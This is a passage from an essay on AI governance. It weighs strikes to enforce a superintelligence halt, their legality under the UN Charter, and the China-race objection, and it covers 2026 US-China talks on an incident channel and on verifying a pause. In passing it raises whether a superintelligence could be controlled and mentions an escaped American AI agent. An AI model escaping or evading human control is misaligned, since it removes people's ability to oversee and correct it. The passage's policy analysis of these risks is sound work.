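Yudkowsky's conclusion depends heavily on how likely he thinks extinction is. Suppose a strike on a nuclear power had a one-in-20 chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, which is an expected 50 million deaths. To save more lives than that, the strike would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. He thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so he would easily accept this. Someone who shared the 3% estimate of the median expert in the 2022 tournament would have to believe that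 one strike removed a fifth of the danger.

Past strikes give little reason to believe that bombing could enforce a halt. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret weapons program. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor was more successful, but Syria was weak and had no obvious way to rebuild. Nobody can safely bomb the United States or China, the states most able to build superintelligence.

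Such a strike would also normally be illegal. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Even states that claim a right to strike first usually say the attack must be imminent, and a training run is not an attack. The Security Council could authorize strikes, but China and the United States could each veto a strike on its own data centers. So in practice the rule would apply only to weaker countries, whose people could fairly complain that powerful countries had exempted themselves.

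### Whether a halt hands the lead to China

Many opponents of a halt would reject it even if no one proposed sanctions or strikes, because they expect China to keep building while America stops. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) warns that a moratorium would give geopolitical rivals a dangerous advantage. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. Amodei agrees that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

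The objection is strongest against a long American halt that doesn't wait for China, such as the domestic pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a halt by the United States alone as the easiest first step, but lists the size of the American lead among the open questions. If the lead is 12 months and China keeps up its pace, China will catch up after a year of the halt.

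China might take longer than that, because some of its progress comes from America. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it hopes to stay within a year or two of the best American models by smuggling chips and stealing advances, and to win by applying AI better. If half its progress came from copying, an American halt would roughly double the time it needed to catch up. Passing America would be harder still, because all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI, according to Fithian. A halt of several months would therefore be a modest gamble, but a five-year halt would be a very large one.

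Some writers also doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. But China would benefit from an American halt even if it didn't want superintelligence, because models only somewhat better than today's would give it more military and commercial power.

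How bad a Chinese lead would be depends on whether anyone could control the system. If nobody could, a Chinese superintelligence would be no more dangerous than an American one, and the only objection to a unilateral halt is that it would achieve nothing. If its owners could control it, a one-party state might use it to make its power permanent, and a liberal has good reason to fear that more than an American lead. Many people who cite China seem to assume control is possible, while many who want a halt assume it isn't, so they often argue without addressing this disagreement.

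A joint halt avoids the objection if both sides can verify it, but so far neither the US nor China has asked for one. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence exactly where it was and that China's position was the same. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The summit produced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a plan for a channel to report incidents, but no formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The American text called the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text called it "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both.

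VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that McGuire thinks this may be close to the most that current relations allow, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. Chinese academics also have doubts about American motives. A Fudan University analysis examines the commercial considerations behind Anthropic's call for a pause as well as its technical concerns.

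According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were setting up the channel and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A warning line would let Beijing ask whether an escaped American agent was an accident or an attack. But neither side would learn from it how many chips the other had or what they were running, and to verify a pause, inspectors from each country would need to check both in the other's data centers.
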